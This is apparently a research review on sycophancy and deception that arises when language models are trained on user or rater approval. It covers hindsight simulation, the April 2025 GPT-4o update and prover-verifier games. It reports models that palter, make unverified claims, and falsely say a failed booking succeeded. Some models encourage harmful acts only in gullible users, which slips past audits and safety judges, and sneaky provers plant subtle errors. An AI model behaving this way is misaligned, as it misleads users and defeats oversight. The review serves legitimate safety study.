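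The researchers measure what the customer actually gains. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. If the product meets the requirement, the score is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. For example, if the customer requires 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

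Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 comparisons rated by a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than by people. The larger model played the customer, compared the conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the more satisfying service. To check these ratings, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten cases, and the majority agreed with the model's preference in all ten. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true rate of agreement were 74%, ten matches out of ten would still happen about 5% of the time.

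When ratings were given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' actual benefit fell. Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average benefit of −0.71, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that failed their one requirement. In one conversation from a similar run, a customer bought a $1,010 television after the chatbot said it had 8K resolution, although the chatbot's information gave no resolution for that model.

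In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what these trained models tell customers. They varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product and used a language model to classify the chatbot's claims. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| The chatbot's information about the required feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
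|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A customer can treat the chatbot's claim as evidence in the same way that a user treats a reviewer's approval. Before training on satisfaction, the chatbot claimed a feature for 87.5% of products that had it and 11.8% of products that lacked it, a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. After training, the rates were 97.8% and 67.9%, a ratio of about 1.4, so a claim was only weak evidence that the product had the feature.

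The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge of which products were suitable. The researchers asked it directly, using multiple-choice questions, and measured the probability it gave to each answer. By this measure, its beliefs had changed much less than its claims. In the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, by contrast, models grew worse at recognising their own fabrications. The two results may not conflict, since *Machine Bullshit* acknowledges that this is a rough measure of belief.

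### Four kinds of misleading speech

The change includes more than outright false claims. *Machine Bullshit* distinguishes four kinds of bullshit, a term it takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for its truth.

- **Empty rhetoric** is fluent and appealing but has no useful content. Asked which televisions had an OLED screen, a trained model praised the "deeper blacks" of two products whose screen type it didn't know.
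- **Paltering** uses true statements to mislead, usually by leaving something out. A customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, and the trained model promoted one at $268 as popular and good value. It left out that the filter type was unspecified and that a $302 cleaner certainly had the right filter.
- **Weasel words** are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm commitment, such as "may help" or "some experts believe".
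- **Unverified claims** are confident statements without support. A trained model said that all three microwave ovens had a quick-start button, when it had that information for only two.

After training, more than 80% of replies in the shopping task received the top satisfaction rating of 5, which the researchers report as a 48% increase. The evaluator was apparently again a language model. All four kinds of misleading speech became more common, both in the shopping task and on two sets of questions not used in training. BullshitEval contains 2,400 situations in which an assistant gives advice or recommends a product, and Political Neutrality contains political statements and conspiracy theories. The researchers report the increases as percentages but probably mean percentage points.

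| Increase after training | Shopping | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The effect is much smaller outside the shopping task but fairly consistent, even though the models trained only on selling products. The training rewarded a general way of speaking as well as particular claims about televisions.

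Paltering also became more harmful. The researchers estimated how much each of four kinds of speech lowered the customer's benefit, holding the other three constant. The estimate for paltering rose from 0.49 points before training to 0.89 after, while the estimate for unverified claims fell from 0.58 to 0.53. The paper describes no human shoppers, so the simulated customer presumably made these purchases. If the result carries over to people, reviewers who check each statement separately could miss this harm, because every statement in a paltering reply can be true.

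A language model, o3-mini, did the labelling. To check its labels, the researchers asked 1,200 people to label the same four kinds of speech in 30 conversations, with ten people for each judgement. The model matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the kind of speech. But the people barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.03 for weasel words, 0.11 for paltering, and 0.18 for both empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

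In another check, 300 people saw the model's verdicts and its reasons, and 89% to 96% of their individual judgements agreed with the verdicts. The researchers admit that seeing the reasons probably influenced the participants. The low agreement among unaided people makes the exact increases less certain. It also suggests that reviewers would be unreliable at catching this kind of speech, at least without more information. The participants saw only the conversation, and nobody can reliably spot a misleading omission without knowing what the speaker left out.

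### Ratings given after the consequences

Liang and colleagues propose letting raters find out what happened before they rate. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to harmful ones would be unethical, so in their method, hindsight simulation, a language model simulates them. The customer decides what to buy, the simulator reports whether the product met the requirement, and the rater then gives a verdict. The table shows the method's effect on Llama-2-7B, with Llama-3.1-70B again acting as the customer and rater.

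| Training method | When the rater judges | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | On the spot | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Same | After simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Learning directly from comparisons | On the spot | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Same | After simulated consequences | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Hindsight turned a large average loss into a small gain with both methods, but satisfaction fell from nearly the top of the scale to the equivalent of about 3.8 out of 5. A company that compared the two chatbots by customer ratings alone would have released the harmful one. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3-8B in two other settings, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses.

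The researchers then tested the trained models on people. Two hundred participants each went through one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, and participants chose whether to ask about the required feature, ask about the price or decide. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, then rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product.

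| Results with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, customers liked the two chatbots about equally. Their immediate ratings had no detectable relationship with actual benefit for the chatbot trained on such ratings, but a clear one for the chatbot trained with hindsight. Besides improving the advice, hindsight training therefore made customers' first impressions informative again, although they had no more information than before.

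This matters because reviewers cannot know the results of an AI's advice when they decide whether to use it. Raters can wait for the results, and what they learn can shape the advice that reviewers see later.

The human evidence covers only ten scenarios about imaginary purchases. It also doesn't include the model from before either kind of training, so it can't show how much harm training on immediate ratings did to people compared with no such training. It does show a large difference between two otherwise similar chatbots, measured on people who were not involved in training them.

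Raters who judge in hindsight can also miss part of what the AI did. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that only a $950 model qualified, although its information listed another at $770. The purchase met the requirement, so a rater who learned only that would have been satisfied. By the paper's measure, the customer received 0.81 of the possible benefit and had no way to discover that more was available. In some runs, the researchers gave raters full information about all the products, which brought satisfaction and benefit closer together, but real customers rarely have that information.

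### Errors in the simulated consequences

One objection to simulating consequences is that raters will reward the wrong advice if the simulator is wrong about what happens. Liang and colleagues reply that the simulator doesn't receive the conversation, so nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change the simulated result. For example, a chatbot can make a customer expect 8K resolution, but this won't affect whether the customer gets it in the simulation.

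That reply works well for random errors. Suppose the simulator reports the wrong result 20% of the time, regardless of the product. A suitable purchase then looks suitable 80% of the time and an unsuitable one 20% of the time. The difference shrinks from 100 percentage points to 60, but good advice still earns the higher reward, and more comparisons can make up for the noise. The experiments are consistent with this. The chatbot's own small model predicted outcomes less accurately than Llama-3.1-70B when used as the simulator. Reinforcement learning with the small simulator still produced an average benefit of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for ratings given on the spot.

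Systematic errors in the simulator can still distort training. If the simulator always reports that one brand meets the requirement when it doesn't, training will push the chatbot towards that brand. The chatbot can exploit this error without influencing the simulator, just as a model can exploit a flaw in a reward model that it can't alter. The paper's formal guarantee bounds only the error from looking a limited number of steps ahead. That error shrinks exponentially as the simulation runs longer, but running it longer doesn't correct systematic errors.

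Shopping is also an easy case, because the consequence is whether a product has a listed feature. Predicting the results of medical advice or a research plan is far harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture a long chain of causes. The risk is greatest when the chatbot and the simulator are the same model or learned from the same text. If both have learned the same error about a treatment, the chatbot recommends it, the simulated patient recovers, and the rater approves the advice with more confidence than they would have had without the simulation. Records of real outcomes would expose the mistake, but for advice about health or money, they are available only after someone has acted on it.

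## Training on users' ratings: simulated users and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users are a cheap source of ratings because they already read the chatbot's answers and can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Paid raters usually compare two answers to someone else's question and follow written guidelines. Users rate answers to their own questions, mostly without checking them, and approve of whatever pleases them or seems useful at that moment. For example, a user who badly wants a rash purchase to be a good idea may give a thumbs-up to advice that supports it.

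*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about shared beliefs is consistent with this. A model trained on paid raters' judgements normally has no information about the rater, so it can learn only what wins approval from raters in general. But users' messages reveal their opinions and mood, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to answer different users differently.

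### What a heart predicts

Meta published an unusually detailed account of training on such ratings in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of its chatbot can add a heart to a reply. They do so for about 0.1% of messages, often in conversations about companionship or personal writing, and often to say goodbye.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so a reward model can predict approval very well and still contain little information about correctness.

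Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), both learned from paid annotators.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
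| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so the model learned to end conversations. It once kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This behavior is easy to spot, and giving hearts a lower weight mostly prevented it. The more general change was a warmer, more cheerful tone, which is harder to classify as a fault.

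The 28% increase is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, so a small group of people who click hearts influenced the replies everyone received. The fall in helpfulness is less clear evidence of harm, because the helpfulness score is a prediction of annotators' approval. Han and colleagues report no measure of factual accuracy for the three versions.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

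Experiments with simulated users can go further, because a harmful reply hurts nobody. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the situations they used. Other language models simulated the users and their ratings.

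| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
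| A user asks a political question | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the researchers collected conversations with the current model and kept those with especially good or bad ratings. They then adjusted the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which each apply to one answer rather than comparing two. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

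The researchers didn't tell the model to manipulate anyone, but they chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the simulated users' instructions. They call the setup for advice about harmful acts unrealistic. The booking case is more plausible, because a real user can't see the failed tool call either. That case resembles Lang and colleagues' example of hidden error messages.

In real therapy-style chats, many people would presumably give a low rating to a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore split the simulated users into two groups. One group approved of such encouragement, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other group disapproved, and their descriptions implied that they were independent. When only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour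 in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions differed in some way other than gullibility.

This follows from how the reward works. A model that encouraged everyone would lose the approval of 98% of users, and one that encouraged nobody would lose the approval of the other 2%, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can please both.

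Targeting can also make users' approval useless as a check, even when nearly all users have good judgement. Suppose, as a simplification, that 2% of users approve every harmful reply and 98% reject every one. If a model gave harmful replies to users at random, 2% of those replies would be approved. If it gave them only to the users who approve, all of them would be. Showing the same replies to a random sample of users would not reveal the problem, because about 98% of the sample would reject them.

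### Why an audit of average behaviour misses this

An auditor who draws 100 of these conversations at random will find two with manipulable users on average, and has a 13% chance of finding none. Two harmful replies in 100 could look like ordinary mistakes. The auditor would have to sort the conversations by type of user to see that the model had treated one group badly every time.

Standard benchmarks have a more basic weakness, because their prompts may contain none of the cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark on their trained models. The scores often didn't change, even for models trained entirely on manipulable users, and the model trained with 2% manipulable users showed no difference from the original model. A larger benchmark of the same kind wouldn't help, because an auditor would need conversations like those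 used in training, which usually only the developer has.

The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into the training. This improved the benchmark scores but did little in the therapy-style chats, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. This is probably because a model can learn to behave well in the situations that the safety examples cover and still follow the ratings elsewhere, just as it learned to treat two groups of users differently. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

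They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, act as a judge and remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The judges often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking case, a judge stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

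A judge of this kind works as a second rater, so training favours whatever both the user and the judge approve, which can include subtler manipulation. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the judges filtered out most of the harmful replies. The model still became harmful because it learned from borderline conversations that the judges had let through.

Asking the model to explain itself didn't help much either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. It gave similar justifications when asked afterwards. This finding comes from reading examples rather than from measurement, but it suggests that a reviewer who checks the stated reasons could find them reassuring.

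### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case with real users began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It finished the rollout the next day. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

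The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An added reward can have this effect without any change to the existing one. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the reward based on users' ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the ratings reward has a weight of 0.3, the frank answer's total is still higher by 0.4. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer's total is higher by 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used.

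Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of these tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage. These users seemed to like the model.

Experienced staff who tried the model by hand were less happy, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a subjective impression was reason enough to hold back an update with good metrics. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

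The expert testers and the test users had disagreed, and OpenAI followed the users, whose ratings were closer to the new training signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups, whether or not its advice is any better. The test users had little reason to notice sycophancy, and some of them probably enjoyed it. The expert testers knew OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and judged the model partly against them. Their vague unease was therefore better evidence about sycophancy than the users' favourable ratings.

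OpenAI may have had a more specific warning about the new model's sycophancy than its own account suggests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the problem before the launch. OpenAI has said that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style.

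The cause is also hard to determine. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. Lambert, writing from outside the company, likewise suspects that a reward model for thumbs ratings was too easy to over-optimise. But OpenAI names several combined changes, and its account doesn't mention a version trained without the rating signal, which would be needed to isolate that signal's effect.

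Timing is another reason not to blame the new thumbs signal for all of the sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the late-March version that OpenAI restored. If the thumbs signal was new in April, as OpenAI says, something else had already made the model too agreeable.

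Users noticed the problem within days of the release. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". The flattery was obvious because this user already knew the idea was bad. Someone with a real business plan doesn't know the right answer in advance, which may partly explain why the A/B test didn't reveal the problem. Testers can check for flattery by asking for opinions on work they know to be bad.

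OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. It still had a commercial incentive to please users. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

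### How much of the agreement comes from ratings

Researchers had linked sycophancy to human preferences well before this update. The best-known work is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), it found that widely used AI assistants were sycophantic, and that both people and the reward models trained on their choices often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer.

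Yang and colleagues tested whether this preference is the main cause. They studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran every copy on three sycophancy benchmarks, which covered giving up correct answers, echoing the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, the models scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

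This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, and perhaps not the largest one in these models. In OLMo 3, one of the three, the tendency to echo opinions rose from 82% to 94% in a final stage that used automatic checks of correctness. Human ratings could still have contributed indirectly. Developers sometimes use existing models to write the example answers, and if people's preferences have already shaped those models, the new model could learn sycophancy by imitating them. The three models also learned from published preference data, not from live ratings by their own users, so these results don't show how the thumbs signal affected GPT-4o.

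Other researchers disagree about when sycophancy begins during training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that traces it to very early in OLMo 3's training, and another that concludes models show little of it until developers train them to be assistants.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated grader, also a Claude model, judged 9% of these sycophantic. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

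Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Pushback may well cause some of this difference. But part of it may come from how sycophancy was defined, because the grader also considered whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and a conversation without a challenge can't fail on that point.

To reduce the problem, Anthropic trained newer models on artificial conversations about relationships, with a separate copy of Claude grading the replies against the company's written principles. It then tested these models by having them continue real conversations in which an earlier model had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the thumbs buttons, so their ratings helped to find failures but weren't used as the reward. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.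 Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models.

Anthropic's later assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 calls its sycophancy "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but notes a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, apparently the opposite fault. Both results come from the developer's own tests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each benchmark sets its own number of turns and its own wording for the user's objection, which makes developers difficult to compare. The paper cites work in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average, across ten models and seven tasks. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that such challenges make chat models drop a correct answer 10% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the wording.

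### When the reviewer asks "Are you sure?"

Reviewers often challenge a model when they doubt its answer, and treat its response as evidence. Suppose that, when challenged, a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones. If there are only two possible answers, a change multiplies the odds that the first answer was wrong by c/k. If the model changes its answer whenever someone questions it, c = k = 1, and the reviewer learns nothing from the change.

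In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, all older than the current generation. "Agentic scaffolding" refers to the rounds of feedback and revision that surround AI agents, which the experiment imitated with simple follow-up messages. The models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, was genuine. They changed 4% to 11% of their verdicts when asked whether they were sure, and 15% to 34% when told that they were wrong and the opposite was true.

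The paper calls this second kind of challenge "false pressure", but the user always took the opposite side from the model, and so was right whenever the model was wrong. The results therefore show whether the model gives way more readily when the objection is justified.

The published figures conflict, but under either set, a change of verdict doesn't suggest that the first verdict was wrong. On average, 19.4% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which implies that accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3 points. The models were right about 60% of the time at first, so the first pair of figures means that they abandoned 32% of their right answers and corrected 15% of their wrong ones. If the reported fall is correct instead, the shares are about 26% and 24%. The corrected share divided by the abandoned share, c/k, is therefore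 below 1 in both cases, at about 0.5 or 0.9.

Jittham argues that human oversight could amplify an AI system's deference, since an observer can't tell whether the system is correcting a mistake or just giving in. The hotel task may exaggerate this deference, because fake reviews are hard to spot and a model that is only 60% reliable has some reason to defer to a person who claims to know better.

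Lee (2026) found in *Room to Reconsider* that a user's challenge to an answer can be informative if the model has space to think. Lee used multiple-choice knowledge questions, and each challenge expressed only the user's doubt about the answer. The table shows results for one small open model, Qwen3-4B, under two limits on reply length.

| Longest reply allowed | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Right answers abandoned (k) | c/k | Change in accuracy |
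|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 12.3% | 8.4% | 1.5 | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 43.2% | 13.6% | 3.2 | +5.7 points |

The model's first answer was wrong 34% of the time. When it changed its answer after a full reply, the first answer had been wrong at least 62% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher, because with four options a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another. The small loss with short replies was within the margin of error.

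Short replies may partly explain the hotel results, since the opening prompt asked for a one-word verdict. But two of the six models reason at length before answering, and they still changed about a quarter of their verdicts when contradicted. The subject probably matters too. A model can often work out where it went wrong on a factual question, but a hotel review contains little information that would help it do so. Lee's models were also far smaller than the leading ones.

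Lee shows that, even with full replies, challenging every answer raises accuracy only when the share of answers that were right at first is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B in the table, that limit is 76%. Another small model, OLMo-2 7B, had a limit of 74% on an easier test. It was already right 77% of the time on that test, and challenging every answer appeared to lower its accuracy slightly. As a model improves, a reviewer who challenges every answer puts more right answers at risk, so it makes sense to challenge only the answers that look doubtful.

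A model's concessions and apologies are a poor guide to whether it has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its full replies by conceding to the user or apologising, yet it abandoned only about 20% of its right answers on the same test. A benchmark that counts only abandoned right answers can also mislead. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activations, the model never abandoned a right answer, which would be a perfect score on such a benchmark, but its rate of correcting wrong answers fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

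The wording of a challenge also affects how much a reviewer learns from the response. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were considerably more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and even more so when users spoke in the first person. Asking the model to recheck a particular step reveals less of the reviewer's opinion than telling it that the answer is wrong. If the model adopts the reviewer's opinion, its agreement gives the reviewer no new information. *SWAY* also cites evidence that this kind of agreement makes people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

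## Ways to make outputs easier to check: legible solutions, AI critics and debate

Rewarding a model for correct answers instead of approved ones removes the incentive to write convincing mistakes, but it can make the model's outputs less legible, meaning that people can less easily tell whether they are correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this when they trained OpenAI models on school mathematics for *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their remedy is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Other researchers leave the output as it is and help the reviewer, either with an AI critic that points out errors or with a debate between two AI systems. Developers who rely on any of these methods need to know whether it still works when the model has been trained to win the approval of the same reviewer, with the same help.

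### When only the answer counts

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for correct final answers to school mathematics problems with known answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, much of the text was unintelligible even when the answer was correct. The reward didn't depend on the text before the answer, so it gave the model no incentive to keep that text readable.

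The researchers then had 75 contractors judge solutions, allowing at most 45 seconds for each. Every contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and never learned which judgements were right. After dropping four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had nearly 16,000 judgements. People judged the trained model's solutions less accurately and more slowly than those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations. OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where a check is most useful.

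If errors rose from 15% to 30% (invented figures), the gap between the true and false positive rates would shrink from 70 percentage points to 40. The four-type example didn't show this effect because it kept the chance of approval fixed for each type of output. In Wen and colleagues' answer-key control, too, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing. So removing human approval from the reward doesn't by itself preserve people's ability to check outputs.

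The size of the effect probably depends on the time limit, since 45 seconds is little time to check a long solution. The developers could also have stopped training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were more legible. Kirchner and colleagues point this out but know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

### Training against a small verifier

The remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, which checks them. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

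1. The researchers split the problems into two halves, so that the prover and the verifier never train on the same problem.
2. They train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. It learns to give the correct one a higher score, using the same formula as a reward model.
3. They train the prover by reinforcement learning in two roles, which its instructions assign at random. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
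4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, labelled as correct or incorrect, and repeat the process with fresh copies of both models.

When the prover in its sneaky role fools the verifier, the trick it used becomes a labelled example of an error in the next round, so the prover has to find another. In its helpful role, the prover has to convince a verifier that has already seen many wrong solutions made to look right.

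The exact reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the solutions in the same batch.

| | Correctness fits the role | Correctness doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Score above average | +v | −v |
| Score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses a point when the verifier finds its correct solution unconvincing. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule after trying a more obvious reward, which gave each prover the verifier's score if the solution's correctness matched the prover's role and a fixed penalty otherwise. Under that reward, the two roles quickly developed different styles. A tiny classifier could tell their solutions apart throughout training, so the verifier could probably sort them by style without learning to spot mistakes. Under the reward in the table, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance by the last round.

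The verifier's size also matters. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote badly. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, possibly because a prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself. The researchers didn't tune the settings for every size, so these limits are rough.

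### What people could check after the training

As the rounds went on, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. The contractors' verdicts were not used in training, so making solutions clearer to a small model also made them clearer to people.

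According to OpenAI, training for legibility improved accuracy only half as much as training on correctness alone. A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), gives the final accuracies as about 60% with legibility training and 80% with correctness alone. The lower accuracy can cancel much of the benefit to the user. Suppose that people misjudge 15% of the legible solutions and 30% of the others, whether the solutions are right or wrong. These rates are invented, but their ratio is close to the reported one.

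| Out of 100 solutions | Legible prover | Trained only for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 51 | 56 |
| Correct and rejected | 9 | 24 |
| Wrong and approved | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong and rejected | 34 | 14 |

The same number of errors gets through in both cases. An approval is much more informative with the legible prover (a likelihood ratio of 5.7 instead of 2.3), and most of its rejected solutions are wrong. But a user who cares only about how many approved solutions are right would see almost no difference.

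The human evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report that people became less accurate at judging its solutions over the rounds, but this finding comes from an earlier pilot study with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers acknowledge that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but learning can't, because it should have made the later rounds easier.

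The examples do show why later errors might be harder to catch. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution adds up the area correctly, then divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. Every other step follows from the one before, but this error raises the number of gallons needed from three to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

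Another comparison dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to RLHF with a reward model that developers keep retraining. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, unless the verifier prevented its accuracy from falling that far. The prover generally took longer to reach that point in later rounds, and some of the larger verifiers eventually kept it from getting there for the whole run. Contractors did not get better at judging the solutions, but this result comes from the same flawed pilot. It is therefore unclear whether rewarding convincingness alone would make solutions more legible to people, and whether the full method works because of the sneaky role.

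Every version of the method needs known answers. The full game uses them twice, to train the verifier and to decide which solutions fit the prover's role. But where an answer key exists, a computer can check the final answer without a reviewer. The method is therefore mainly useful if a model trained on such problems also writes checkable solutions where no key exists. Kirchner and colleagues hope that it will, but they trained on a single set of school problems and didn't test whether it does. An essay or a research plan may not have a final answer to compare with a key.

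Known answers also let the verifier recover after each successful trick. Human reviewers rarely get such a correction. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed more hidden faults after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, which suggests that labelled examples of recent errors could help human reviewers too. The prover in the prover-verifier study wasn't trained against people's verdicts, so the results don't show whether people would keep up with a prover learning to convince them.

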